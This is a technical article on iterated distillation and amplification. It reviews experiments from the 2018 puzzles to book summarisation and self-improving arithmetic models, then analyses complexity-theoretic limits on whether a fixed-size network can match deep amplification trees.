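How fast errors grow from one round to the next depends on the task and the network, so it can only be measured by experiment. Christiano and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2018, on five puzzles that an ordinary program can solve directly. Later projects trained models on book summaries, long sums and the results of their own reasoning. Most changed some part of the distillation and amplification loop, and few measured accuracy separately at each level.

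### Five puzzles and a program in place of the human

In each puzzle, the model receives a set of facts and answers questions about them. In the permutation task, the facts are the 64 single steps of σ and the questions concern its powers. At full size, the other four puzzles are:

| Puzzle | Facts | Question | How H splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z), and a table of values for f | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, ask for y and z, then look up f(y, z) |
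| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What is the sum over all strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums |
| Union find | 64 points in eight separate trees, with one labelled point in each | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Ask for a point on the way from x to the labelled point, then ask about that point |
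| Shortest path | 64 points with 128 one-way links between them | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there |

H is a short program that never sees all the facts together. It can ask simple factual questions, such as where a single step of the permutation leads or whether two points share a link, and it always gets the right answer. It sends every other question to the model.

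The puzzles need trees of different depths. H can handle a pattern with one star alone by looking up two values. Each additional star adds a level to the tree, so a pattern with six stars needs a tree of depth five with 63 people. Finding the value of a variable needs a tree as deep as the longest chain of definitions behind it.

The recursion in the shortest-path task has no fixed depth, because H asks the model the same question that H received. To find the first point on the way from x to y, H asks the model for a candidate. H gets a second candidate either from the model or by picking a neighbour of x at random, and keeps the one that gives the shorter path according to the model's distances. The model first learns correct distances between neighbours, which H can check directly, and then between points further apart as it improves. Unlike Hugh with his question about the bridge, H checks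 each answer, by confirming that the candidate is a neighbour of x.

### Training on the puzzles

Four processes ran at the same time: recording H's decisions, training the predictor H′ on them, producing answers with H′, and training the model. H′ has much less to learn than the model because, like H, it works only with questions and short answers.

The puzzles started with eight items instead of 64. Whenever the model reproduced at least 85% of its training answers, the maximum size went up by one. Half of the training examples had the current maximum size and most of the others were smaller. Answers of "?" didn't count towards the 85%, since a model can predict them without having learned the task. The schedule didn't rely on true answers, because it measured only the model's agreement with the amplified ones. This gradual increase isn't part of IDA, and a network trained on true answers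 also needs it to learn these puzzles in a reasonable time.

The model is a transformer with six layers that process the facts and three more that use the result to answer each question. All the questions about one set of facts share the output of the first six layers, which made training about ten times faster. Each run used between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 sets of facts.

On all five puzzles, the model came close to the accuracy of a network trained on true answers, and at worst learned a little more slowly. The computation doubled, but training took no longer because a separate machine produced the answers in parallel. OpenAI describes the goal as matching ordinary training with less information, not surpassing it. The training loop had no outside objective but was stable on these puzzles. The experiments were partly a response to doubts about whether such a loop would be stable,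 according to a reply under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.

Over all of training, H also answered only about 6,000 queries for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutations, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues expect H′ to need far more data on realistic tasks, where imitating H might require a good language model, but they still expect learning to split a problem to be easier than learning to solve it.

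### Accuracy at each depth

For the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues also plotted accuracy separately for each depth, with one curve for the model alone and another for H′ working with the model. The depths range from second and third powers, which H can find unaided, to 32nd through 63rd powers, which need four levels of help. H′ quickly reaches almost perfect accuracy on second and third powers, and the model follows. Accuracy on the higher powers then rises in order of depth.

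Two gaps between the curves correspond to the two terms in the error bound E_n = e + b·E_(n−1). At any depth, the model alone is always less accurate than H′ with the model's help, because it learns by imitating their joint answers. This gap corresponds to e. H′ with the model's help is slightly less accurate than the model alone is one level down, because H′ needs several of those lower-level answers to be right at once. This gap corresponds to b·E_(n−1). Distillation therefore added errors in this task instead of averaging them out. All the curves drop briefly whenever the puzzles get larger, because the plot shows accuracy at the largest size so far.

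This is direct evidence that a trained model can learn the answers of a deeper tree one level at a time. The plot stops at depth four, a tree of 31 people. Because training was continuous, the plot shows that the model learns the levels in order, but not whether one round of training is enough for each level.

Christiano and colleagues list several simplifications. A program split the questions, so the results are not evidence that people can split real problems or that a network could learn how they do it. Every puzzle has a right answer that a program can compute, unlike the tasks IDA is meant for. The model learned to imitate the amplified system's answers rather than to produce answers that system would rate highly. The questions also came from a distribution that already covered all the subquestions. They expect people to manage the splitting mainly because human organisations often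 outperform individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to organise, because they can work one after another and have no conflicting interests.

### Ought's proposals

In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented IDA. They outlined three projects to develop it further, but they weren't working on any of them and were looking for collaborators.

One project would apply the loop to school mathematics problems that mix words and symbols. For example, given g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, what is the derivative of f at 1? H could ask one helper to write f as a polynomial, another to differentiate it, and a third to evaluate the derivative at 1, which gives 9. Another project would train networks on step-by-step records of ordinary programs running. The last project would have the system decide, for each question, whether to use the fast model or the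 slower amplified one, which would limit the harm from imperfect distillation.

In these projects, a single model would have to learn many ways to split a question. The 2018 study trained a new model for each puzzle, and H mostly split a question into smaller questions of the same kind.

### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used human workers and ordinary text in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Long books took three levels of combining.

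People wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries that the model had written. A second model learned from these comparisons to predict which summary people would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that this second model rated highly. People who judged a higher-level summary read only the model-written summaries beneath it, not the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much if people had needed to read the whole book first.

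The lower-level summaries amplify the person, who can use them to judge a summary of hundreds of pages in a few minutes. Distillation covered only one step. The model learned to do the job of one person in the tree, so summarising a new book still meant running the entire tree. Nobody trained a model to go directly from a book to its final summary. Wu and colleagues explain that this would have required a network able to read very long texts, and would have saved little computation because most of it was used at the bottom level.

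The team tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, with summaries scored from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. In another test, a separate model answered questions about books from the summaries alone. It scored 21.0 on a measure of word overlap with the right answers when given the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when given only the final summary. Part of that drop is probably due to the final summary being shorter.

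Splitting the book into passages caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model hadn't seen the rest of the chapter, so it reported an invitation to dance as a marriage proposal. Extra training higher up the tree didn't help. Models trained on only the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect this was partly because each model trained on summaries from an earlier model, then had to work with its own.

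In the discussion *Summarizing books with human feedback* on the Alignment Forum, someone who appears to have worked on the project calls it a first experiment in recursive oversight. They think the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting the work. For example, the model that summarises chapter two could query a model that has read chapter one to find out who a character is. They also expect training on whole books at once to give better summaries, as long as people can still judge the result.

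### Learning to add longer numbers

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, distilled the full result of each round and used no human judgments. They trained a language model with 582 million weights to add numbers in two ways. In fast addition, the model writes the sum immediately. In slow addition, it adds the last digits, which leaves a shorter problem. For example, it reduces 141 + 123 to a final digit of 4 and the smaller sum 14 + 12.

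The model learned both methods from correct examples with up to six digits. After that, it produced all its own training data. For numbers one digit longer than before, it alternated between taking a slow step and making a fast guess at the whole answer. After several guesses, it chose the most common one. The next version then learned in training to give that answer immediately.

The slow steps play the role of H, and the fast guesses correspond to calls to the current model. Each sum leads to only one smaller sum, so the corresponding tree is a chain. After 22 steps of self-improvement, by Zhang and Parkes's count, the model could add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy, though it had been given correct answers only for numbers of up to six digits. A smaller model went from eight digits to 24.

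Errors eventually ended the training, but Zhang and Parkes delayed this considerably by checking the answers for consistency. They had the model solve many equivalent versions of each problem and discarded the answers if too many disagreed. Earlier attempts at this kind of self-training had usually stalled within a few steps.

### Harder problems without any splitting

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, obtained similar gains with no decomposition at all. They trained a six-layer network with 14 million weights on correct sums of up to 16 digits. The network then answered 17-digit problems directly, trained on its own answers, moved on to 18 digits and so on. It reached 100 digits with almost no errors. (It wrote numbers with the last digit first, which makes carrying easier.)

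This worked because a network trained on problems up to a certain length can often solve slightly longer ones. In IDA's notation, Amplify(H, A) was just A, so a model can improve over many rounds without gaining levels of consultation.

Harder tasks required removing wrong answers. When the network wrote numbers in the usual order, its accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short. Once they discarded suspiciously short answers, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

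For multiplication, they trained five networks from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On five-digit by six-digit problems, the networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the kept answers were right. With both the vote and the length check, the system started from problems with up to five digits in each number and reached nearly perfect accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit problems after 31 rounds. Without them, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds. In a maze puzzle, a vote among three networks worked about as well as checking each path with a program.

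These votes resemble reliability amplification, but they come from separately trained networks instead of copies of one model. Voting helped because the networks often made different mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also deliberately added wrong answers to the training data for the addition task. The network tolerated them up to a point, and tolerated more after 20 rounds than after five. Mistakes that resembled its own, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more harm than random numbers. The network also memorized some wrong answers and kept repeating them, but it could still solve longer problems correctly. This supports the idea that a student can treat scattered errors as exceptions and learn the underlying rule, even though the 2018 permutation model never outperformed its teacher.

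In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a language model write progressively simpler versions of difficult integrals and learn from solving them. A small Llama model's accuracy on undergraduate-level integrals rose from 1% to 82%. But the model uses the simpler integrals only as practice and doesn't combine their answers to solve the harder one. Integrals also differ from IDA's target tasks because a computer can check a proposed solution.

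In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to write subquestions by reinforcement learning, with a reward that multiplies a quality score by a score for correct formatting. These subquestions then guide the training of a second model through a distillation step. The training questions have known answers, unlike IDA's target tasks.

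### Reasoning models and the missing half of the loop

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train them by checking the final answer automatically and using reinforcement learning to make chains that pass more likely. This reasoning resembles amplification because it lets the model produce a better answer than it could immediately.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) makes this resemblance precise. It treats a thought as an action that changes the model's internal state τ but leaves the outside situation s alone. Let v(s, τ) be the total reward the model can expect from that point. Suppose that a standard procedure for improving the model's choices favours two thoughts in a row, which take the internal state from τ to τ′ and then to τ″. Then

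v(s, τ″) > v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

Each thought leaves the model in a better position to act, much as each helpful subanswer does for H. But the result depends on having a reward to define which position is better, and in IDA only H's judgment defines that.

The usual training of reasoning models also lacks distillation in IDA's sense. It makes the model better at long reasoning, but doesn't specifically train it to reach the same conclusion without the reasoning. With distillation, the gains could multiply. If a model learned to do 100 steps of reasoning in one step, a chain of 100 new steps could do the work of 10,000 old ones, and a second perfect round would raise that to a million. Zhang and Parkes tried this kind of loop on addition, where each round let the model add numbers only one digit longer.

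### Deep Cogito's released models

Deep Cogito, a start-up in San Francisco, claims to use IDA to train general-purpose language models. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announces four models with 70 billion to 671 billion weights. The company has a model reason at length, then trains it to predict the result of its own reasoning. Deep Cogito's chief executive, Arora, compares the method to AlphaGo's self-play in VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*.

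Deep Cogito trained the three smaller models mainly to improve the answers they give without visible reasoning. The largest model also received feedback on the reasoning itself, to discourage roundabout paths to the answer. Deep Cogito reports that this model matches the latest version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while using chains of thought that are 60% shorter. Deep Cogito says that training eight models, including earlier and smaller ones, cost less than $3.5 million in total.

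This is a looser use of the term "IDA" than Christiano's. The announcement describes no human who splits questions and combines the answers, and it gives neither the number of rounds nor the accuracy after each one. The 60% figure compares Cogito with another company's model, so it doesn't show how much distillation shortened Cogito's own reasoning. Deep Cogito also started from capable models. The full release names, listed in Willison (2025), identify three as versions of Meta's Llama and the largest as a version of a DeepSeek model.

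There is little independent evidence. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek* reports on a later release, Cogito v2.1, and includes a chart in which that model uses an average of 4,894 tokens per benchmark question, the fewest of the models compared, while Gemini 2.5 Pro uses 9,178. But the article attributes the performance claims to Deep Cogito, and the benchmark results VentureBeat reported for the first models also came from the company. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* described the work as still in its early stages. Independent confirmation of every score would show that the models perform well, not that each round adds a level of depth.

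### Which experiments test the depth claim

| Experiment | What was amplified | What the model learned to produce | Outside reward or true answers | Was depth measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five puzzles, 2018 | A program, then H′, with calls to the model | The final answer | Only for simple facts | Yes, for permutations, up to depth four |
| Book summaries, 2021 | People who read the model's lower-level summaries | One step of the tree | Human examples and comparisons | Scores by level, but no distillation of the whole tree |
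| Addition, 2023 | The model, with slow steps and a vote | The final answer | Only up to six digits | Indirectly, by number of digits |
| Self-labelled puzzles, 2025 | Nothing, or a vote among networks | The final answer, with written steps for multiplication | Only for the easiest problems in the main runs | No, only difficulty |
| Simpler integrals, 2025 | Nothing, though the model practised on easier versions | Solutions to integrals | A computer can check solutions | No |
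| Learned subquestions, 2026 | A model guided by subquestions | Answers to the original questions | Yes | No |
| Cogito v2, 2025 | The model, with longer reasoning | Better immediate answers and shorter reasoning | Not specified | No |

The permutation experiment is the strongest test because it measured each depth separately and the model had to give the final answer directly, as a single item, however high the power. The addition experiment reached a much longer chain, but the model also had more computation for longer problems. It wrote its answer one character at a time, and each character took another pass through part of the network, so a 29-digit sum took far more passes than a six-digit one.

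A stricter test would use an H that makes systematic mistakes. In the permutation task, HCH_4 is always right on powers up to 63, so any model that answers correctly agrees with the tree. If H sometimes split questions badly, researchers could check whether A_4 makes the same mistakes as HCH_4, and A_3 the same mistakes as HCH_3. None of these projects made that comparison. It would require training in separate rounds and running each tree in full, which is feasible at small depths. It would also require a second model trained only on its own unaided answers, because Lee and colleagues found that such training alone can produce large gains.

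## Whether a network of fixed size can match a deep tree

The largest tree in the permutation experiment had 31 people, far fewer than the billions that deeper trees can contain. For any one depth, a large enough network can give the tree's answers directly. But if the trees deepen as the questions get longer, a network that stays the same size, or grows only slowly, cannot match them in general.

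### Any one depth

A large enough neural network can exactly match a tree of any fixed depth if questions and answers have a maximum length and a circuit can reproduce what H does in a single turn. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which turns some true-or-false inputs into one output. In one turn, H reads everything received so far and writes either the next subquestion or the final answer. Someone who asks two subquestions takes three turns, and someone at the bottom of the tree takes one. With b = 2 and n = 4, the whole tree takes 15 × 3 + 16 = 61 turns, so 61 copies of H's circuit, wired together, give the answers of HCH_4. Neural networks can imitate gates, so a large enough network can do the same. With b = 10 and n = 10, this construction needs about 22 billion copies.

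This circuit is also long from input to output. Because H asks subquestions one at a time, all 61 turns may have to happen in order. If H asked both subquestions at once, the longest sequence would be nine turns, two for each of the four upper levels and one for the bottom. A network has to fit this sequence into its layers unless it can reach the same answers another way.

In principle, a network could match the tree without a circuit for H by storing a table of every possible question and the tree's answer. A limit on length makes the number of questions finite, so a matching network always exists for a fixed depth and length. But it may be far too large to build. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 10¹⁴³ questions of 100 characters.

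### Trees that deepen with the question

The quantified formulas show how quickly the network's size may have to grow. A formula with n variables needs a tree of depth n, in which each person does only a polynomial amount of work. Suppose that for each formula length some network always gave the tree's answer, and that the size of these networks grew only polynomially with the length. Circuits can carry out a network's arithmetic with a polynomial increase in size, and a polynomial-time program can turn instances of any PSPACE problem into quantified formulas. Every problem in PSPACE would then have polynomial-size circuits.

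P/poly is the class of problems that a family of polynomial-size circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input length (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*). The definition doesn't restrict how anyone finds the circuits, so even if developers spent a trillion years training a separate polynomial-size network for each length, the problem those networks solved would still be in P/poly. Therefore, if PSPACE is not inside P/poly, no improvement in training can produce polynomial-size networks that match these trees on every question.

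Nobody has proved that PSPACE lies outside P/poly, but complexity theorists expect it, because otherwise a debate of two statements could replace a polynomially long one on any question in PSPACE. The first debater would write down a network that supposedly answers every formula up to the relevant length. The second would try to name a formula on which the network's answer differs from the one H would give after consulting the network, and the judge would check only that formula. If no such formula exists, the network satisfies M(Q) = H(Q, M), and only the correct answers satisfy that equation, because every chain of questions about formulas ends. The judge could then run the network on the original question. The polynomial hierarchy would therefore collapse to its second level. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published results of this kind in 1980.

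The argument concerns all formulas as their length grows without limit, so it doesn't give a depth at which a particular network must fail. It also doesn't rule out networks of exponential size, which can contain the whole tree.

### One pass through a transformer

A single forward pass of a transformer is more limited than polynomial-size circuits in general, because the number of layers is fixed. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each list, and a small network then updates each list separately. Each layer can process all the tokens at the same time, but a chain of dependent steps has to pass through the layers one by one.

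Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that constant-depth, logspace-uniform threshold circuits can simulate a broad class of transformers. The theorem covers any transformer that reads n tokens, stores each number in O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n), and uses small networks that can run in memory proportional to their own input. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are true. "Constant-depth" means that a longer input can make the circuit wider but not deeper, and "logspace-uniform" means that a program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length. These transformers can therefore solve only problems in uniform TC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits solve at polynomial size.

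O(log n) bits are just enough to record a token's position in the input. Li and colleagues show that if the number of bits stays constant, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits cannot take a majority vote over a long input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to far more precise arithmetic than anyone would use in practice. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

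This limit means that no transformer of this kind can answer every quantified formula in one pass. Every problem in uniform TC⁰ is also in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory, and theorists have proved that L is smaller than PSPACE. Such a transformer may not even match HCH_0. Given enough time and paper, H can solve a system of linear equations by eliminating one variable after another, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that these transformers cannot solve all such systems unless uniform TC⁰ equals P. They stress that their limits apply to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, and that a real transformer may solve short cases easily.

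A transformer can solve some tree-shaped problems with about one layer for each level of the tree, but a fixed number of layers probably isn't enough for trees of every depth. In *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) study questions such as (6 + 2) · (4 − 5), where the answer at each point of the tree depends on the answers below it. In their formal version, each point has a vector of d numbers, and its answer is whichever of its children's answers best matches that vector. They prove that for any L and n, some transformer with L − 1 layers and O(d + log n) numbers per token answers every such question with at most n points and depth at most L. Each layer computes answers for the lowest unanswered points from their children's answers, and the next layer uses the results. They also prove that no fixed number of layers is enough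 for all these questions unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs.

The result of one layer per level doesn't directly apply to IDA, because these transformers receive the entire tree as input, with one token for each point, while in HCH the input is only the question at the top. A formula with 30 variables might fit on a single line, but its tree has over two billion people, so a network using this method would first have to write out a tree far larger than the question.

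### Repeated layers and written steps

Some transformers reuse a block of layers, running it more times for longer inputs. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that such a transformer can decide whether a string of length n belongs to any given regular language, using eight layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and nine final layers. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. They prove a similar result for deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. An ordinary transformer can contain the same repeated layers written out in full, so 32 layers are enough for graphs with up to 128 points, and 80 layers for graphs with up to 2.1 billion. Solving these problems by making the layers wider instead would require the width to grow superpolynomially, assuming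 standard conjectures.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that looped transformers can also combine long sequences of operations with few weights and close to the smallest possible depth. But *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that if one run of the block has constant depth, r runs correspond to a circuit whose depth is only of order r. Even polynomially many runs therefore give only polynomial-size circuits, so the compression argument still applies.

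Chain of thought has a similar effect, because each written token starts another pass. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before its answer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

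A transformer that writes t(n) tokens can thus do anything a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps. The lower bound assumes slightly idealised attention and normalisation, but the upper bounds do not need these assumptions. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) builds on the same time bounds. In a related result, Li and colleagues prove that with constant precision, T tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates if the length of the list of numbers for each token grows logarithmically with the length of the input.

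| How the model answers | What it can solve | Can it answer every quantified formula? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, fixed layers, constant precision | Only problems in AC⁰ | No |
| One pass, fixed layers, O(log n) bits | Only problems in uniform TC⁰ | No |
| Layers repeated about log n times | Includes all regular languages and graph connectivity | No |
| Chain of thought with O(log n) tokens | Only problems in L | No |
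| Chain of thought with O(n) tokens | Includes all regular languages | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Chain of thought of polynomial length | Exactly the problems in P | Only if P = PSPACE |
| A separate polynomial-size network for each length | Only problems in P/poly | Only if PSPACE is inside P/poly |

Writing out steps therefore lets a fixed model do much more than it can in a single pass, but it still can't match every tree of polynomial depth. Hubinger's strategy for EXP uses trees of exponential depth. A fixed transformer with a polynomial chain of thought can't match all of those either, and this doesn't depend on any conjecture, because the transformer stays within P and EXP is provably larger than P.

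### Typical questions and wasteful trees

The theorems about whole classes don't settle whether a network can match the tree well enough for IDA, because IDA needs a match only on the questions that arise. A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on almost every input that comes up in practice.

He and colleagues make this distinction precise. They call a task "inherently serial" if no constant-depth circuit of the kind described above solves every input, though a circuit could still solve nearly all of them. A task is "average-case serial" if such circuits fail on at least some fixed share of long inputs, and "maximally serial" if they can do no better than guess. The same limits apply to any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times, no matter how the transformer was trained.

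Their example of a maximally serial task is close to the permutation puzzle. The task is to find the result of applying n rearrangements in order, each chosen at random from A₅, a set of 60 ways to rearrange five items. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as theorists expect, a single pass can do no better than guess once n is large. As predicted, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought were accurate on short sequences but did no better than guessing on longer ones. Adding layers raised the length at which they failed. Restricting attention to typical questions therefore doesn't always help. For some problems in PSPACE, too, a small network that handled most questions could be used to handle all of them.

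Questions about transit systems may be much easier for a network of fixed size, partly because trees often do unnecessary work. Suppose a formula with 30 variables consists of ten conditions that must all hold, each involving three variables that appear in no other condition. H's usual strategy still builds the full tree of over two billion people. A network could instead evaluate the ten small formulas separately, each of which would need a tree of only 15 people.

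The permutation task has a shortcut too. In H's tree for the 63rd power, the 31 people together take all 63 single steps, one after another. Unlike H, the network receives all the facts at once, so it could work out where each of the 64 items goes after two steps, use that to find where each goes after four, and continue to 8, 16 and 32. A suitable combination of these jumps gives any power up to 63, so six stages can replace 63 steps. This kind of regularity could let a small network match a much larger tree.

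Even if a network could learn a shortcut to the final answer, IDA may not be able to teach it, because training also depends on answers to intermediate questions. Suppose H wants to predict some property of a molecule. A huge tree could do this by simulating the quantum mechanics of its electrons in many small calculations. A network might be able to learn to predict the property from simple patterns but not to do the calculations. If A_3 can't carry out one stage of the simulation, H can't complete it, and later models never receive the correct answers they would need to learn the patterns. The developers would then need measurements of real molecules or a different way to split the problem.

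### Go and chess without search

Results from board games show how much of a search's playing strength a network can learn. In a 40-day run of AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Silver and colleagues measured strength on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games for each one it loses. The complete program reached 5,185, while the network alone, playing its highest-rated move without looking ahead, reached 3,055.

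By the usual formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program, even though it had trained over 29 million games to imitate that program's search. It was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144. One pass of the later network therefore nearly matched an earlier network with search, but was far weaker than the later network with search.

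*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with 270 million weights, trained on positions from 10 million chess games. Stockfish 16, a strong program that uses search, scored the possible moves in those positions. The trained network evaluates each legal move once and plays the best. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but it remained weaker than Stockfish. These networks match many but not all of their teachers' decisions, including some that took the teachers a great deal of search.

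### Multi-step questions without written steps

Language models often fail at much shallower problems when they have to answer immediately. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models on questions that join two facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. H could answer such a question with two subquestions, so the matching tree has a depth of one. The team removed questions whose subject and answer appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, because a model might remember the connection. They counted how often a model answered correctly when it knew both facts.

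The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the missing link was a country, but only 5% or 6% of the time when it was a year. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. With chain of thought, accuracy was much higher for every type of link and improved clearly with size. The models evidently contained the facts and could combine them in some cases, so a general inability to take two steps in one pass does not explain the failures on years.

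Newer models can carry out more steps, but still only a few. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model is given the end point of one path and has to name the first point on it, which requires tracing the path back to the centre. They trained each model on paths of only one length and showed it no intermediate steps.

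A small transformer with eight layers learned to handle three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven with worked examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted a model as handling a given number of steps if it did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of paths. Models released since then may go further. When the models that Xu and colleagues trained could write out their steps, they solved twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

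On harder mathematics, He and colleagues erased reasoning models' chains of thought just before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points across open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, tested on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. This shows how much those models depend on their written work, but it probably understates what they could do in one pass, because the developers had trained them to reason in writing rather than to answer directly.

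*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests models built to make decisions in a single pass. It uses a separate reasoning model to identify which of 738 realistic items require written thought. On those items, models with 27 billion weights scored between 62% and 70%, and smaller ones between 53% and 60%. Every model scored 21 to 38 points higher on the other items, where it did close to its best.

Starting from a model already trained to reason didn't help. On the realistic items, one-pass models with 4 billion weights scored 87.2% and 87.4% with the two kinds of starting model, and those with 9 billion scored 90.1% with both. On a separate test of tracking a changing situation, the 4-billion-weight model scored 50% when it started from the reasoning model and 70% when it started from the other. Learning to reason well in writing apparently doesn't teach a model to do the same work in one pass,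 so distillation has to train that ability separately.

### Training written reasoning into the weights

Some methods train a network to do multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) starts with a teacher network that does write them out, such as the roughly seventy tokens needed to multiply two five-digit numbers. A second network learns to predict the teacher's internal activations from the question alone. A student network then answers using these predictions, which are a compressed form of the teacher's reasoning.

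*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) uses a simpler procedure. The model first learns to write every step and then the answer. Training then removes the steps a few tokens at a time, until the model goes straight from the question to the answer. With this method, GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million weights, multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. When trained from the start to answer without steps, it couldn't get beyond four-digit numbers. A larger model, Mistral 7B, answered over half of a set of school mathematics problems without writing any steps.

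The model writes the product of two nine-digit numbers one digit at a time, starting with the last. It makes one pass for each of up to 18 digits, and each pass can use the digits already written. The multiplication result therefore doesn't show that all the work fits into one pass. But a full written calculation would take far more passes, so the training did move a good deal of work into the network.

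Both methods also give the model more information than IDA's usual distillation, which uses only questions and final answers. Developers could keep records of how H split each question and use them to train the model gradually, as long as they didn't require it to retain those steps.

### What an "arbitrarily capable" learner assumes

Donovan's condition that the learner be "arbitrarily capable" combines several assumptions. The network must be large enough for some setting of its weights to reproduce the tree's answers. Training must find such a setting in a reasonable time, from examples that developers can collect. The compression argument concerns only the first assumption, and a network that satisfies it may still fail the others.

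*The Depth Ceiling* reports that language models trained directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step puzzles could often solve puzzles with up to eight steps without further training. The same networks could therefore carry out the longer computation, but training on the longer puzzles didn't teach them to do it. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't raise its three-step limit either.

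The order of training made a large difference. Xu and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass with almost perfect accuracy. Those transformers trained on short and long problems together, so they could learn a few steps first and then extend the method. IDA also trains models on subquestions at every depth, so it avoids the hardest version of the search problem, in which the model gets no useful feedback until it has discovered the entire method.

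Theory is less reassuring about how much data and computation distillation needs. Boix-Adserà shows that few examples suffice whenever perfect distillation is possible, but this result does not include an efficient way to find the student. It also assumes that the learner can inspect the whole teacher, including its weights if the teacher is a network. In IDA, part of the teacher is a human, so the developers see only what H asks and answers, unless they replace H with the predictor H′. Boix-Adserà also warns against expecting to distil arbitrary networks into simpler ones unless their weights have some helpful structure.

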